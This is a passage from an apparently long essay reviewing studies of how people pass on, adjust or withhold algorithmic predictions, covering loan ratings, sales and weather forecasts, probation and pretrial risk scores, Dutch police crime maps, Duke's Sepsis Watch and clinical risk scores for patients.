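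The computer's ratings showed no similar pattern in the third year, which suggests that the firms hadn't changed. Officers also became more candid about firms they ended up keeping, so expecting a successor was enough to prompt this candor.

An example with invented numbers shows why a successor matters in the paper's model. Suppose the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be good or bad at her job. Good officers make sound loans 80% of the time and bad officers 20%. When a loan is unsound, a good officer notices 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. An officer who reports trouble reveals that she made an unsound loan, but also that she noticed. The bank's estimate of the chance that she is good falls from 50% to 43%. If she keeps quiet and nobody else checks the loan, the estimate stays at about 50%, so she doesn't report the problem.

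Now suppose a successor has an even chance of noticing the trouble, and will report it because he didn't make the loan. If the bank expects honest reports, its estimate of the first officer falls to 8% if he reports the trouble and rises to 62% if he doesn't notice it. Staying silent therefore gives her an average of 35%, below the 43% she gets by reporting the trouble herself.

The officers' later careers fit this account. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. The damage to an officer's career was two to four times as large if a successor revealed the bad news instead. A successor who downgraded a firm in the first six months suffered no penalty.

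Rotation loses some of what the previous officer knew about the firm. It also works only if the successor can see the problem too. A borrower in trouble usually stays in trouble, but the next nurse on a ward may find that a patient's score has already fallen, and she can't tell whether anyone reported the earlier, higher score.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

Loan officers have an interest in a favourable rating, while planners who adjust sales forecasts generally want them to be accurate. Their software forecasts demand for each product, and they change the figure before other managers use it to plan production or order stock. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain and observed the meetings where managers approved the changes. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts.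 A food manufacturer adjusted 91%, while a retailer that had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week adjusted 8%.

At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments usually helped, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made forecasts worse. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so a planner is likely to make one only when she has solid information, such as news of a coming promotion that isn't in the software's data. Planners seemed to make some of the small changes mainly to show that they were doing their jobs.

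Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. In more than a third of the upward adjustments, the software's forecast was already too high and the planner raised it further. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports the same difference and attributes it to a general bias towards optimism. Planners also hear from sales and marketing colleagues who are enthusiastic about their own campaigns.

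Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. Their measure probably exaggerates this gain because it divides the error by actual sales. If a planner forecasts 100 units and the company sells 50, the error is 100%, but if she forecasts 50 and it sells 100, the error is only 50%. A few products that sold far less than expected could therefore account for much of the average. But downward adjustments also did better on the median error, which a few extreme cases can't affect much, so the difference is real even if 20 points is too high.

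When the retailer's planners adjusted forecasts upward, they more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. Often they were choosing a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out, rather than predicting sales. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 for this reason.

That could be a sensible amount to stock, but the planners called it a forecast. A manager who took 550 as expected sales and added a safety margin of 10% would order 605. This is substitution, because the manager expects a prediction and gets a stock target, even though the planner did not mean to mislead anyone. From a log of both figures, the company could see only that the planners kept making the forecasts worse. To find out why, it would have had to ask them what their numbers meant.

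### Rain that seldom came

At The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, meteorologists edit guidance from computer systems before publishing forecasts. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of the channel's rain forecasts for 42 American locations with what happened. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right.

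The study suggests that the editing software may have caused this. The meteorologists edited descriptions rather than percentages. When they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, a program made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry, so it may have treated all low percentages as nearly equivalent. If so, the published percentage could have been wrong even when the meteorologists chose the right description. Another possible explanation is that broadcasters overstate the chance of rain because viewers complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine, but the study doesn't show this.

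A viewer who knew the channel's record could take a forecast of 20% to mean 5.5%. But if the program gave the same 20% to days with different chances of rain, the viewer couldn't tell those days apart.

Bickel and Kim conclude that the meteorologists added considerable skill as well as bias. The meteorologists rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, and those forecasts were poor. Some of the difference from the shorter-range forecasts arises because weather is harder to predict further ahead. To measure what the meteorologists contributed, the researchers would have needed the computer's unedited forecasts for the same days.

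A later study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), comes closer to a comparison with a direct channel because it includes forecasts that the US National Weather Service publishes itself. It covers almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. In most cases, The Weather Channel added no skill to the government's forecasts. In the warm months, its next-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by an average of 0.6 percentage points, down from 6.4 in the earlier study.

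The National Weather Service erred in the other direction, partly because of how its website displayed low risks. The site did not show a 0% chance of rain and generally left out 10% as well. The researchers counted a missing figure as zero, as most readers probably would, so some of their 0% days must have had a 10% forecast.

### Overrides in federal supervision

Federal probation officers in the United States also change a system's output. They score each person they supervise on 15 risk factors, and the total places the person in one of four risk levels, which determine how closely officers supervise them. An officer who disagrees with the level can assign another, but must give a reason and get a supervisor's approval. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people and found that officers had overridden the level for 10.6% of them. About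 99% of the overrides raised the level.

The researchers then checked who was arrested again within two years. They measured how well the risk levels predicted this using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Among people whose risk levels officers had overridden, the original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' levels scored 0.56.

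Most of this loss came from a single policy that allowed officers to raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence. Officers put 93% of the people they overrode under this policy into the highest level. The AUC for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51, as expected, since giving nearly everyone the same level removes the differences between them. Where officers used their own discretion, the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

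The study counts an arrest for a minor offence the same as an arrest for a serious one. As with Virginia's decision grid, an officer may accept the prediction but think that a new sex offence would be much worse than most other offences, and a measure of prediction can't settle whether that's right. Some discretionary overrides weren't about risk. In nearly 9% of them, the reason given was electronic monitoring of the person's location, which takes up more of an officer's time. A colleague who reads "high risk" in the file may therefore mistake it for a prediction, like the manager who reads the retailer's stock target as a forecast.

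Closer supervision might also have prevented some arrests, making a correct override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels. That argument doesn't work, because both sets cover the same people and so must have the same overall rate.

Their figures support a better argument. Officers used their discretion to move about 5,100 people from low risk to the next level up. After overrides, the arrest rate at that level was 7.6%. Among people whose original score had put them at that level, most of whom officers then moved higher still, it was 20.6%. If the first group had been as risky as the second, slightly closer supervision would have had to prevent over 60% of its expected arrests. That seems unlikely, so most of these overrides were probably wrong as predictions.

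### Why some changes helped

The Swiss loan officers and the American probation officers both worked with a simple score, could openly depart from it and often needed someone's approval. The loan officers' changes helped predict defaults, but the probation officers' changes made predictions of arrest less accurate.

The most likely reason is that the loan officers more often had information that wasn't in the score. They had dealt with the firm and could judge its managers, who aren't described in the accounts. By contrast, over half of the reasons probation officers gave for discretionary overrides involved factors already in the score, such as drug problems and criminal history. Officers cited substance abuse in a quarter of these overrides. They seem to have thought that the score gave such factors too little weight, so they counted them again. The large adjustments to sales forecasts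 also fit this explanation, since planners tended to make them when they knew about an event that the software hadn't taken into account.

However, private knowledge doesn't guarantee a better forecast or decision. Planners often knew about a promotion and still overestimated what it would sell. Officers at the European bank met their customers and may have learned a lot about them, but they could use that knowledge only by changing the facts they entered, and they were paid for changing them in one direction.

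The loan officers' work was also easier to check, because a credit rating is meant to predict default, while an arrest is only part of what a probation officer worries about. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from how researchers measured success rather than from how well the officers used what they knew.

An organisation could investigate this in its own records by grouping changes by the reason given and checking each group against outcomes. It might find, for instance, that nurses are nearly always right when they report a faulty sensor but no better than chance when they say a patient looks well. Few organisations could do this now. In a survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

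Banning all changes would remove the useful ones and might not stop the rest. Cohen and colleagues warn that probation officers who couldn't override a score might manipulate the answers that produce it. The European bank had already banned its loan officers from making overrides, and its official systems recorded none.

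## Fieldwork: what intermediaries do with predictions they cannot explain

Fieldworkers can ask intermediaries why they changed an output, and sometimes see changes that the software did not log. A researcher who spends two years at one police station can explain how its staff handled predictions, but cannot tell how many other stations do the same or, usually, whether crime rose or fell as a result.

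Fieldwork is especially useful when intermediaries don't know how a system reached its output. They may have to find reasons for a prediction, defend it without any, or quietly stop using it.

### Crime predictions at a Dutch police station

In 2015 the Dutch police tested software called the Crime Anticipation System in five large cities, and then introduced it nationally. Each week it predicted where and when common crimes such as burglary and car theft were most likely, and coloured the riskiest squares on a map. The managers who decided where to send patrols never really looked at the map and left it to intelligence officers, back-office staff who had previously searched police databases on request.

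Waardenburg followed these officers at one station for 31 months, observing them for 565 hours and conducting 33 interviews with officers, managers, data scientists and patrol officers. She reported the study in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021) and later published it with Huysman and Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

At first, the officers were what Waardenburg calls *messengers*. For four types of crime, they went through every time slot in a drop-down menu, 168 selections in all, and typed each prediction into a Word document. The weekly list had about 28 time slots and 56 locations. The officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true, and they assumed the managers knew what was behind each one. The lists were complete and accurate, but the managers found them too long and ignored them, so they learned little more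 than they would have without them.

The managers wanted short advice, and one of them urged the officers to dare to add suspects. The officers became *interpreters*. They cut the list to five time slots and two locations, and explained the predictions they kept with reasons that did not come from the system. They mentioned outdated locks, student housing or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, and sometimes named people who had committed crimes in the area before.

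The police had kept data on individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but the officers added names when they relayed its predictions to managers. Someone who audited only the model would have found no personal data and missed the names.

The officers knew enough to notice faults in the system but couldn't get anyone to fix them. People who are burgled between leaving home at eight and returning at six can report only a ten-hour window. The officers worked out from police reports that the system seemed to use the start of the window, which explained why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. When they suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. An officer also pointed out that the system was predicting car burglaries where cars weren't allowed, but a data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

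Other changes were more doubtful. The officers removed burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before, but the model already used the number of burglaries in the previous two weeks and the time since the last one. The officers were probably counting the same evidence twice, as the federal probation officers seem to have done.

Eventually they trusted their own analysis more than the system's and became *curators*. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that helped them label and search police reports. The tool showed past patterns but made no predictions. One officer said they would first see a problem in their own data, then check whether the system supported their judgment. Used this way, the system could make them more confident but was unlikely to change their minds.

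The managers now received a single slide with a short piece of advice, such as testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights. The slide gave neither the evidence for the advice nor its source, which is about as far as uncertainty absorption can go. The managers looked at their phones during the presentations and usually did what the officers advised.

The officers stopped naming a source for their advice, and the managers went on believing that it came from the system's predictions when it no longer did. The officers don't seem to have lied outright. The data scientists also thought that the officers were still translating the system's output for the police. The head of the intelligence department thought that managers needed only a clear recommendation and should be kept out of the choice of tools.

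### Credit for a fall in burglaries

The managers' trust came partly from a 47% fall in burglaries in the station's area over one year, while the officers were still acting as interpreters. The station won a national award for the largest reduction, and in internal messages the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. They then invited the officers to their regular meetings and set aside about the first 20 minutes for the officers' advice.

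The fall in burglaries was weak evidence that the algorithm worked. Waardenburg notes that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. The station with the largest fall in the country also probably had some luck, because burglary numbers vary by chance from year to year. The managers had been acting on a list from which the officers had removed most of the predictions, so even if the patrols did prevent burglaries, the officers' choices may have mattered more than the model.

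Once the officers had replaced the predictions altogether, the managers could no longer learn from experience how good the system was. Suppose the officers' advice is right 60% of the time, and the system's own predictions would have been right 40% of the time. The managers see a success rate of 60% and attribute it to the system. If they then use the system without the officers to save money, the rate drops to 40% and they can't explain why. If the numbers were reversed, the managers might scrap a system that was better than the officers' advice.

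Nobody compared the officers' advice with the system's predictions in this way, so the study doesn't show whether the substitution made policing better or worse. The officers, who had started as low-status support staff, did gain from it. One told Waardenburg that they now had a seat at the table.

### Could someone have explained the predictions?

Waardenburg attributes the substitution mainly to the algorithm's opacity. The officers couldn't find out why a square turned red, so they couldn't translate the prediction into advice and fell back on methods they understood. The data scientists encouraged the view that the algorithm couldn't be explained by saying that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning.

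However, the model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. It calculates the probability p of a crime from 47 variables:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₄₇x₄₇

Each x is a fact about the square, such as the number of recent burglaries or the average house price, and each β is the weight the model has learned for it. To see why one square scores higher than an average one, a data scientist could compare them term by term and list the largest differences. One officer had asked for such a list, saying that even a top three would help. The list wouldn't show what causes burglaries, and it can mislead when variables are correlated, as house prices and other neighbourhood statistics are. But the officers could have used it to see whether a prediction came mainly from recent crime or from the type of neighbourhood.

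The obstacle seems to have been at least partly organisational. The data scientists worked in a different building from the officers, met them about twice a year and thought they needed only the maps. Waardenburg says that this separation hindered interaction between the groups and that the outcome might differ in a less hierarchical organisation. She adds that police managers value brevity, whereas radiologists, for example, might want as much evidence as possible.

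With a current language model, the officers would get a reason within seconds, but that reason might have no more to do with the calculation than their own remarks about locks and student housing did.

Waardenburg became so much a part of the department that she helped new officers learn the system. Her closeness to the officers is probably why they let her see a practice they hid from their managers, but it may also have led her to share their view of the data scientists. The practice extended beyond one station. At meetings she attended, intelligence officers from elsewhere in the country collectively stressed the need to replace predictions, though she couldn't count how many actually did.

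### Phoning doctors about sepsis

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina also gave its staff a system they couldn't explain, but the nurses there kept passing on its output. The system, Sepsis Watch, uses deep learning to estimate which emergency patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues explain in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that earlier automated alerts had worn out the staff without improving patients' outcomes. So when the hospital launched Sepsis Watch in November 2018, it sent the output to rapid response nurses, who work throughout the hospital, and had them phone the emergency doctors.

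A nurse with a tablet sees a coloured card for each emergency patient. Black means that the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, while red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk. For each black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's chart and calls the doctor in charge. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse follows up until staff have done the recommended tests and given the recommended drugs. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk, or roughly ten calls in a 12-hour shift.

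The designers gave explanations a low priority. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, point out that doctors routinely use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. Sepsis also has many causes, but its treatment is largely the same for all of them, so a nurse could give useful advice without knowing the reason for a score. By contrast, a Dutch police intelligence officer said that he needed the reason for a prediction in order to choose a response, because a history of crime in the area called for patrols, while wealthy homes called for a warning to residents.

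In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, says that when doctors asked for the reasons behind a warning, she had no good answer because the warning was based on an algorithm.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. One nurse described a typical call. The nurse gave the patient's name and said he was at high risk of sepsis, mentioned his cough and the test and antibiotics the doctor had already ordered, and then asked whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. These details showed that the nurse had read the chart, and the doctor could check them. Like the Dutch officers' reasons, they weren't necessarily what the model had based its prediction on, but the nurse didn't claim they were.

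Ending with a question also avoided telling a doctor what to do. The nurses had rarely dealt with the emergency doctors before, and one said that doctors who didn't know them wouldn't take well to being urged to start antibiotics. Elish and Watkins, who studied the system's introduction, describe how nurses worked around professional hierarchies and put emotional effort into communicating the scores. According to Data & Society's *disruption and repair*, the nurses drew on what they knew of the team's schedules and asked doctors how they were doing to gauge their moods. The nurses' calls about two patients with the same score could therefore be quite different, for reasons unrelated to the patients' health.

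The nurses were also uncomfortable calling about a patient whose chart was nearly empty, so they often waited for more information. By then, the doctor might be in the middle of a resuscitation and out of reach for another hour or two. The model predicts sepsis within the next four hours, so these delays could use up much of the warning time. But an earlier call, with nothing to support the score, might not have persuaded the doctor.

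### What the doctors heard

Several doctors were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One told Sandhu and colleagues that every call disrupted the work, and that calls with no new information were even less helpful. Another said that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later.

This complaint describes a real problem, even if the doctor exaggerated. The model's inputs include doctors' actions as well as patients' conditions, because including those actions improves its predictions. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders a test, the order itself can raise the score, and a nurse then phones him with a warning. If he takes the call as a second opinion, he counts his own suspicion twice. The doctor who complained had noticed the connection, but a less experienced one might not.

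Some doctors feared a malpractice claim if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. In the early weeks, they asked the nurses who they were and whether the calls had something to do with lawsuits. The formal models include this fear as an extra penalty for wrongly overruling a machine. The phone call may increase that penalty, since the nurse knows that the doctor received a warning.

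Expecting a call could also have an effect, though the evidence from Duke is one doctor's impression. The doctor described becoming more alert to sepsis because of a feeling that the Sepsis Watch staff were watching from upstairs and about to phone. BancaMia's loan committees similarly did better when they knew a score was coming.

### Did the nurses make the system usable?

Data & Society calls the nurses' efforts "repair work" and considers them crucial to the system's introduction. Some evidence supports this. The hospital's earlier alerts had failed, but the nurses used Sepsis Watch throughout the pilot, and Duke extended it to two community hospitals in June 2019. The doctors had little reason to welcome the calls, so the nurses' tact probably helped.

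But the nurses were only one of the differences from the earlier alerts. Duke had also built a new model, trained the staff and spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships in the month before the launch. The project team described Sepsis Watch as a tool to support doctors and nurses, and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its presentations. To measure the nurses' contribution separately, the hospital would have had to send the same scores directly to some of the doctors.

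Continued use doesn't show that patients benefited either. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues left results for patients to a later evaluation. Many of the researchers had helped to build the system, as had four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed. The doctors' criticisms are more convincing because the doctors were speaking to members of the team that had built it.

Duke learned that it could have too many intermediaries. At first, the rapid response nurse asked a charge nurse, who managed patient intake, to remind the bedside nurses about treatments. The team found that this information needed to go straight to the people caring for the patient, so it had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse instead. This cut out the charge nurse, who had only forwarded messages, and kept the rapid response nurse, who read the chart and answered questions.

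The Duke nurses turned a warning into a question for someone senior to them, but a warning passed down a hierarchy can become an order. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, who was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged sepsis. In response, the charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately.

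### Overrides that leave no record

Pretrial officers in the United States can change a recommendation in more ways than official counts of overrides show. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and visited eight jurisdictions. She spoke to 48 of them in Virginia, where officers use the same kind of checklist and decision grid as in the randomised trial there.

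An officer in Virginia can formally override the grid's recommendation by giving the court a written reason. State guidelines say that officers shouldn't do this in more than 15% of cases. Riley counts less formal changes as overrides too, and distinguishes them along four dimensions:

- *Formality* is the extent to which conventions, rules or policies govern the behaviour.
- *Traceability* is whether a record of it exists and identifies the officer.
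- *Observability* is who can see it, such as the judge or the public.
- *Enforceability* is whether it breaks an explicit rule.

Applied to practices that Riley describes in Virginia, these dimensions give roughly the following picture:

| What the officer does | Formal? | Traceable? | Can the judge see it? | Against a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the grid and explains why | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only above the 15% limit |
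| Describes aggravating circumstances without overriding | Partly | Yes, but not as an override | Yes, as part of the report | No |
| Changes an answer to see if the recommendation changes | No | The report shows only the final answer | No | Hard to say |
| Decides that a defendant is too drunk or hostile to interview | Partly | Sometimes, in a note | Only that the score is missing | No |

The third practice resembles what loan officers did at the European bank. One pretrial officer told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, he would go back and "play with" the answers on employment and drug abuse to see whether they made a difference. If they did, he sometimes gave the defendant the benefit.

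It would be hard to prove that he broke a rule, because the definitions are loose. The manual counts past drug treatment as a sign of drug abuse but sets no limit on how long ago it took place. Two officers at the same agency defined employment differently. One counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week, while the other required 30 and excluded odd jobs. A defendant who works 25 hours would get an extra risk point from the second officer but not from the first, and a judge would see only the result.

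The 15% limit can make agreement with the grid look higher than it is. In the trial, officers departed from the grid in 20% of the cases it covered. An agency could now meet the limit without any change in its officers' opinions if they expressed some of their disagreement in the case description. Riley reports that officers use written explanations this way. She can't say how often, and a researcher with the state's database would have trouble finding out because these cases would count as agreement.

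### Why officers depart from the grid

The trial showed that officers' recommendations were more cautious than the grid's, but not why. Several told Riley that they feared blame. One said he would recommend against bond for anyone accused of rape, whatever the grid advised, because he would rather have the judge overrule him than have the pretrial agency blamed if the person attacked someone else.

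This makes sense for the officer but misleads the judge, who may read the recommendation as a professional opinion that the defendant is dangerous. The officer is relying on the judge to correct the recommendation. If the judge follows it because the officer has investigated the case, neither has really decided whether the defendant should be in jail.

One agency protected itself differently, by putting a disclaimer on every report after prosecutors had blamed its officers for recommending release in cases of domestic violence and child sex offences. The disclaimer said that the recommendation was generated automatically and didn't reflect the personal or professional opinion of anyone at the agency. The agency is at least open about where the recommendation came from, but the judge receives advice that nobody will defend or answer for.

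Other officers disagreed with the choice of outcomes the grid was meant to prevent. The checklist covers missed court dates and new arrests, but one officer was afraid that a homeless defendant who used heroin every day would die if released. Checking her overrides against arrest records would not account for this concern.

Pretrial staff still have discretion when there is no formal override. In one place without an override policy, the head of pretrial services built a good relationship with the judges, brought cake to their meetings and arranged for them to receive narratives written by her supervisors. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres and doesn't need to interview defendants, so local officers have little room to alter the scores. But these officers also write reports on defendants' finances, drug use and past conduct, which they can use to persuade a judge to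 depart from the score.

Riley's interviews show that these practices exist and how people describe them, but they are a poor guide to how common the practices are. In the first phase, she recruited mainly from places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations, and she could interview only people who agreed to talk. Some officers probably adjust scores but wouldn't admit it to a researcher, and others said they never overrode the grid.

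### When there is no score

In Virginia, a defendant gets a score only after an interview in jail, which requires the cooperation of the jail's staff. Pretrial officers suspected that some guards falsely told them defendants had declined because the guards didn't want to arrange the interview. Other guards asked defendants if they wanted to talk to the pretrial agency but didn't explain what it was for, and many defendants said no.

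The judge then sees a report without a score and may infer that the defendant wouldn't cooperate. A public defender told Riley that courts hold it against her clients, although refusing to talk to a pretrial officer has nothing to do with turning up for trial.

Recipients in some of the formal models also read silence as a sign that the sender is hiding something, but here the judge draws that conclusion about the wrong person. The silence may have begun two steps earlier, with a guard who wanted less work, but the defendant suffers the consequences. One pretrial manager raised the problem with the sheriff but concluded that little could be done, because the jail was far from the sheriff's office and nobody monitored what the guards said.

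A pretrial agency could reduce the harm by stating why a score is missing, but the officer often has only the guard's account. "The jail reported that he declined" would be more accurate than "he declined". It would also leave the judge in some doubt, which is appropriate when nobody knows what happened.

### A risk score that judges never see

In Pennsylvania, the designers of a risk assessment tool withheld the score themselves. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) studied the tool, which the state introduced in 2020 to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. It gives each defendant 0 to 18 points for factors such as age and previous convictions, and classes the total as low, typical or high risk.

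An earlier version would have shown judges the score and how it compared with other people's. The state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public comments, most of them strongly negative, and many critics argued that the tool would reinforce racial bias. The commission removed the most controversial parts one by one. In the final version, judges see only a small box containing "Additional Information" for defendants at low or high risk and "NA" for those in between. "Additional Information" is a prompt to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background.

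Putting the safest and the riskiest defendants under one label can destroy nearly all the information in the score. Suppose the software rates 100 defendants as low risk, 200 as typical and 100 as high risk, and 20%, 40% and 60% of these groups reoffend. The low-risk and high-risk defendants are all labelled "Additional Information", and 80 of those 200 people reoffend, which is 40%. The typical defendants are labelled "NA", and 40% of them reoffend too. A judge who sees the label therefore learns nothing about the defendant's chance of reoffending, even though the software has sorted people well.

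The label was supposed to lead judges to a report that would tell them more. But some judges habitually ordered reports for every trial case, others almost never did, and nearly half of those Pruss interviewed found the reports unhelpful. Only two of the 15 judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case where it had changed their decision to order a report. Some didn't know where to find the box on the form. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe the county used such a tool.

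Pruss could check this finding against the commission's own analysis, which showed that judges ordered reports no more often after the tool's introduction. Only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to an interview, but those who did probably knew more about risk tools than most, so other judges are unlikely to have used the tool more. Her interviews showed that distrust of algorithms was only part of the explanation, because even judges who strongly supported other risk tools had no use for this one. Several judges wanted more detail, such as the risk category itself or how the tool had calculated it.

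If judges had paid attention to the label, it might have done harm. One judge pointed out that people know the label comes from a risk tool, so "Additional Information" might make them wonder how dangerous the defendant is. A defendant who got the label because he was low-risk could then seem more dangerous. Getting a report can also take 60 days or more, which he might spend in jail.

Hiding the score may still have been better than showing it. Activists who had opposed the tool saw the weaker version as a victory because it would do less damage, and they may be right if judges would have used the scores to lengthen sentences. Neither the interviews nor the commission's analysis can settle this, because no judge in Pennsylvania received the full score from this tool.

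The design would also have given more influence to probation officers, another group of intermediaries. They prepare the pre-sentence reports, and judges told Pruss that the officers have enormous discretion in doing so. In one county, the officer who writes the report also recommends the sentence.

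## Surveys and interviews: what people say about passing on AI output

Surveys and interviews can reach patients and clients, who rarely appear in the fieldwork on hospitals, police and courts. However, these methods record only what people say they do or would do.

### What studies of patients covered

Heart disease was the most common subject of the ten studies that Walsh and colleagues reviewed, and most of the predictions concerned prevention or the choice of treatment. Telling patients about a prediction usually led to more conversation, but not always to other changes. In one study, lay health workers phoned and wrote to people who might benefit from statins. The people contacted were more likely to discuss cholesterol treatment with a doctor, but most of these discussions didn't end in a prescription, and cholesterol levels fell no more than in the comparison group. In a larger study,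 however, patients who saw a graph of their own risk were more likely to reach their cholesterol targets.

Most of the tools showed the result directly to patients, to prepare them for a talk with a clinician. The studies therefore provide more evidence about screens and printouts than about what doctors say. Few described how anyone communicated the results, and Walsh and colleagues call for research on the discussions between patients and clinicians. They also did not cover whether doctors understand the predictions, although a doctor who misreads a score will pass on the mistake.

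### Reasons not to know a score

Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, interviewed 22 general practitioners (GPs) in England and 23 people who had experienced depression. One GP imagined using a tool that predicted a relapse of depression. If he did nothing about a high score and the patient relapsed, the record would show that he had known about the risk. Brigden, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection*, described a 2022 workshop on a cancer risk tool. Participants pointed out that clinicians don't have to act on a risk they don't know about.

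Some doctors worry about even looking at the output. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, asked 19 US physicians about a hypothetical tool that recommends drugs and doses. These physicians already must click through pop-up safety warnings before prescribing certain drugs, and each click becomes part of the medical record. They didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would be recorded in the same way, and said they would avoid opening one because of this uncertainty. A doctor who chose not to see a recommendation couldn't tell the patient about it.

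But the fear of being sued can also lead doctors to use a score. GPs told Moriarty and colleagues that a recognised score for blood clots helped them show they had made a safe decision. The difference may be that a high clot score leads to a standard next step, while a GP may have little to offer someone at high risk of another depression. Patients saw this problem too, and wanted to hear about a high risk only if some support came with it.

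A clinician might also withhold a score to protect the patient from how other clinicians might use it. Staff in *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on the utility of chronic postsurgical pain prediction profiles* warned that patients known to have a high risk of lasting pain could be excluded from surgery.

Even a willing doctor has little time. GPs described ten-minute appointments and said that a tool with many questions could take another five or ten minutes. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2026) looked at a model that predicts depression after childbirth. Most patients wanted a health professional to explain the model's result, but most of the professionals didn't feel qualified to do it.

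Some doctors pass on a score mainly to persuade the patient. One GP told Moriarty and colleagues that he didn't need a sore-throat score for his own judgement, but used it to convince patients that they didn't need antibiotics. If he mentions the score only when it matches his judgement, his patients will think the two always match.

### One risk in three formats

A doctor who does pass on a score must choose how to put it. Suppose a model gives a woman a 6% risk of a stroke in the next ten years, and the average for women of her age is 4%. These statements are all true:

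| Format | What the doctor could say |
|---|---|
| Relative risk | "Your risk is 50% higher than average." |
| Absolute risk | "Your risk over ten years is 6%. The average is 4%." |
| Count out of 100 | "Of 100 women like you, six will have a stroke within ten years and 94 won't. The average is four." |

The relative risk sounds most alarming and gives her the least information. It would be the same if her risk were 0.6% and the average 0.4%, or 60% and 40%. The other two formats contain the same numbers, but the count also shows her the 94 women who will be fine.

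The doctor can influence her decision in the same way when describing a treatment. A drug that reduces her risk of stroke from 6% to 4% cuts it by a third, which means it prevents a stroke in two of every 100 women who take it. If the drug also causes bleeding in two of every 100, the doctor could say that it "cuts your risk by a third, with a 2% chance of bleeding". Both effects happen to two women in 100, but the benefit sounds much larger. The period also matters, since a 6% risk over ten years is only about 0.6% a year.

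Most of the people Moriarty and colleagues interviewed preferred "one in ten" to "10%". One woman said that with a 40% risk she could picture 39 other people standing beside her. Others wanted only "low", "medium" or "high", because they lost interest when given numbers. Nobody tested whether people understood one format better. In the pretrial experiment, changing percentages to counts made no difference to the recommendations. Leaving out the baseline is probably a bigger danger than using percentages.

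Risk categories are harder to act on when a score is close to the cutoff. The tool in Benda and colleagues' study recommended a mental health referral for any risk above 30%. One health professional who was shown a score of 32% didn't know whether to call the obstetrician, a social worker or a psychiatrist.

Brigden and colleagues suggest combining words, numbers and pictures. Patients who stop listening at the first number would still get the description in words, and those who distrust that description could check it against the number.

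### Seeing the score alone or with a clinician

A hospital could also release the score directly to the patient, as many already do with laboratory results. In the United States, patients have broad rights to see their electronic records, so some may find an AI prediction before anyone has discussed it with them.

Patients in Benda and colleagues' study disagreed about how they should receive the result. One wanted to see it in the online portal first, because visits left no time to think. Another thought patients should come in and have someone explain everything. A young patient in *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of the Clinical Utility of Predictive Risk Models*, a study of symptoms during chemotherapy, had told her clinician that she didn't want to know.

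With direct release, the patient receives the score even if the doctor is short of time, afraid of a lawsuit or inclined to soften bad news. The patient can also come to the appointment with questions, which makes it harder for the doctor to leave things out.

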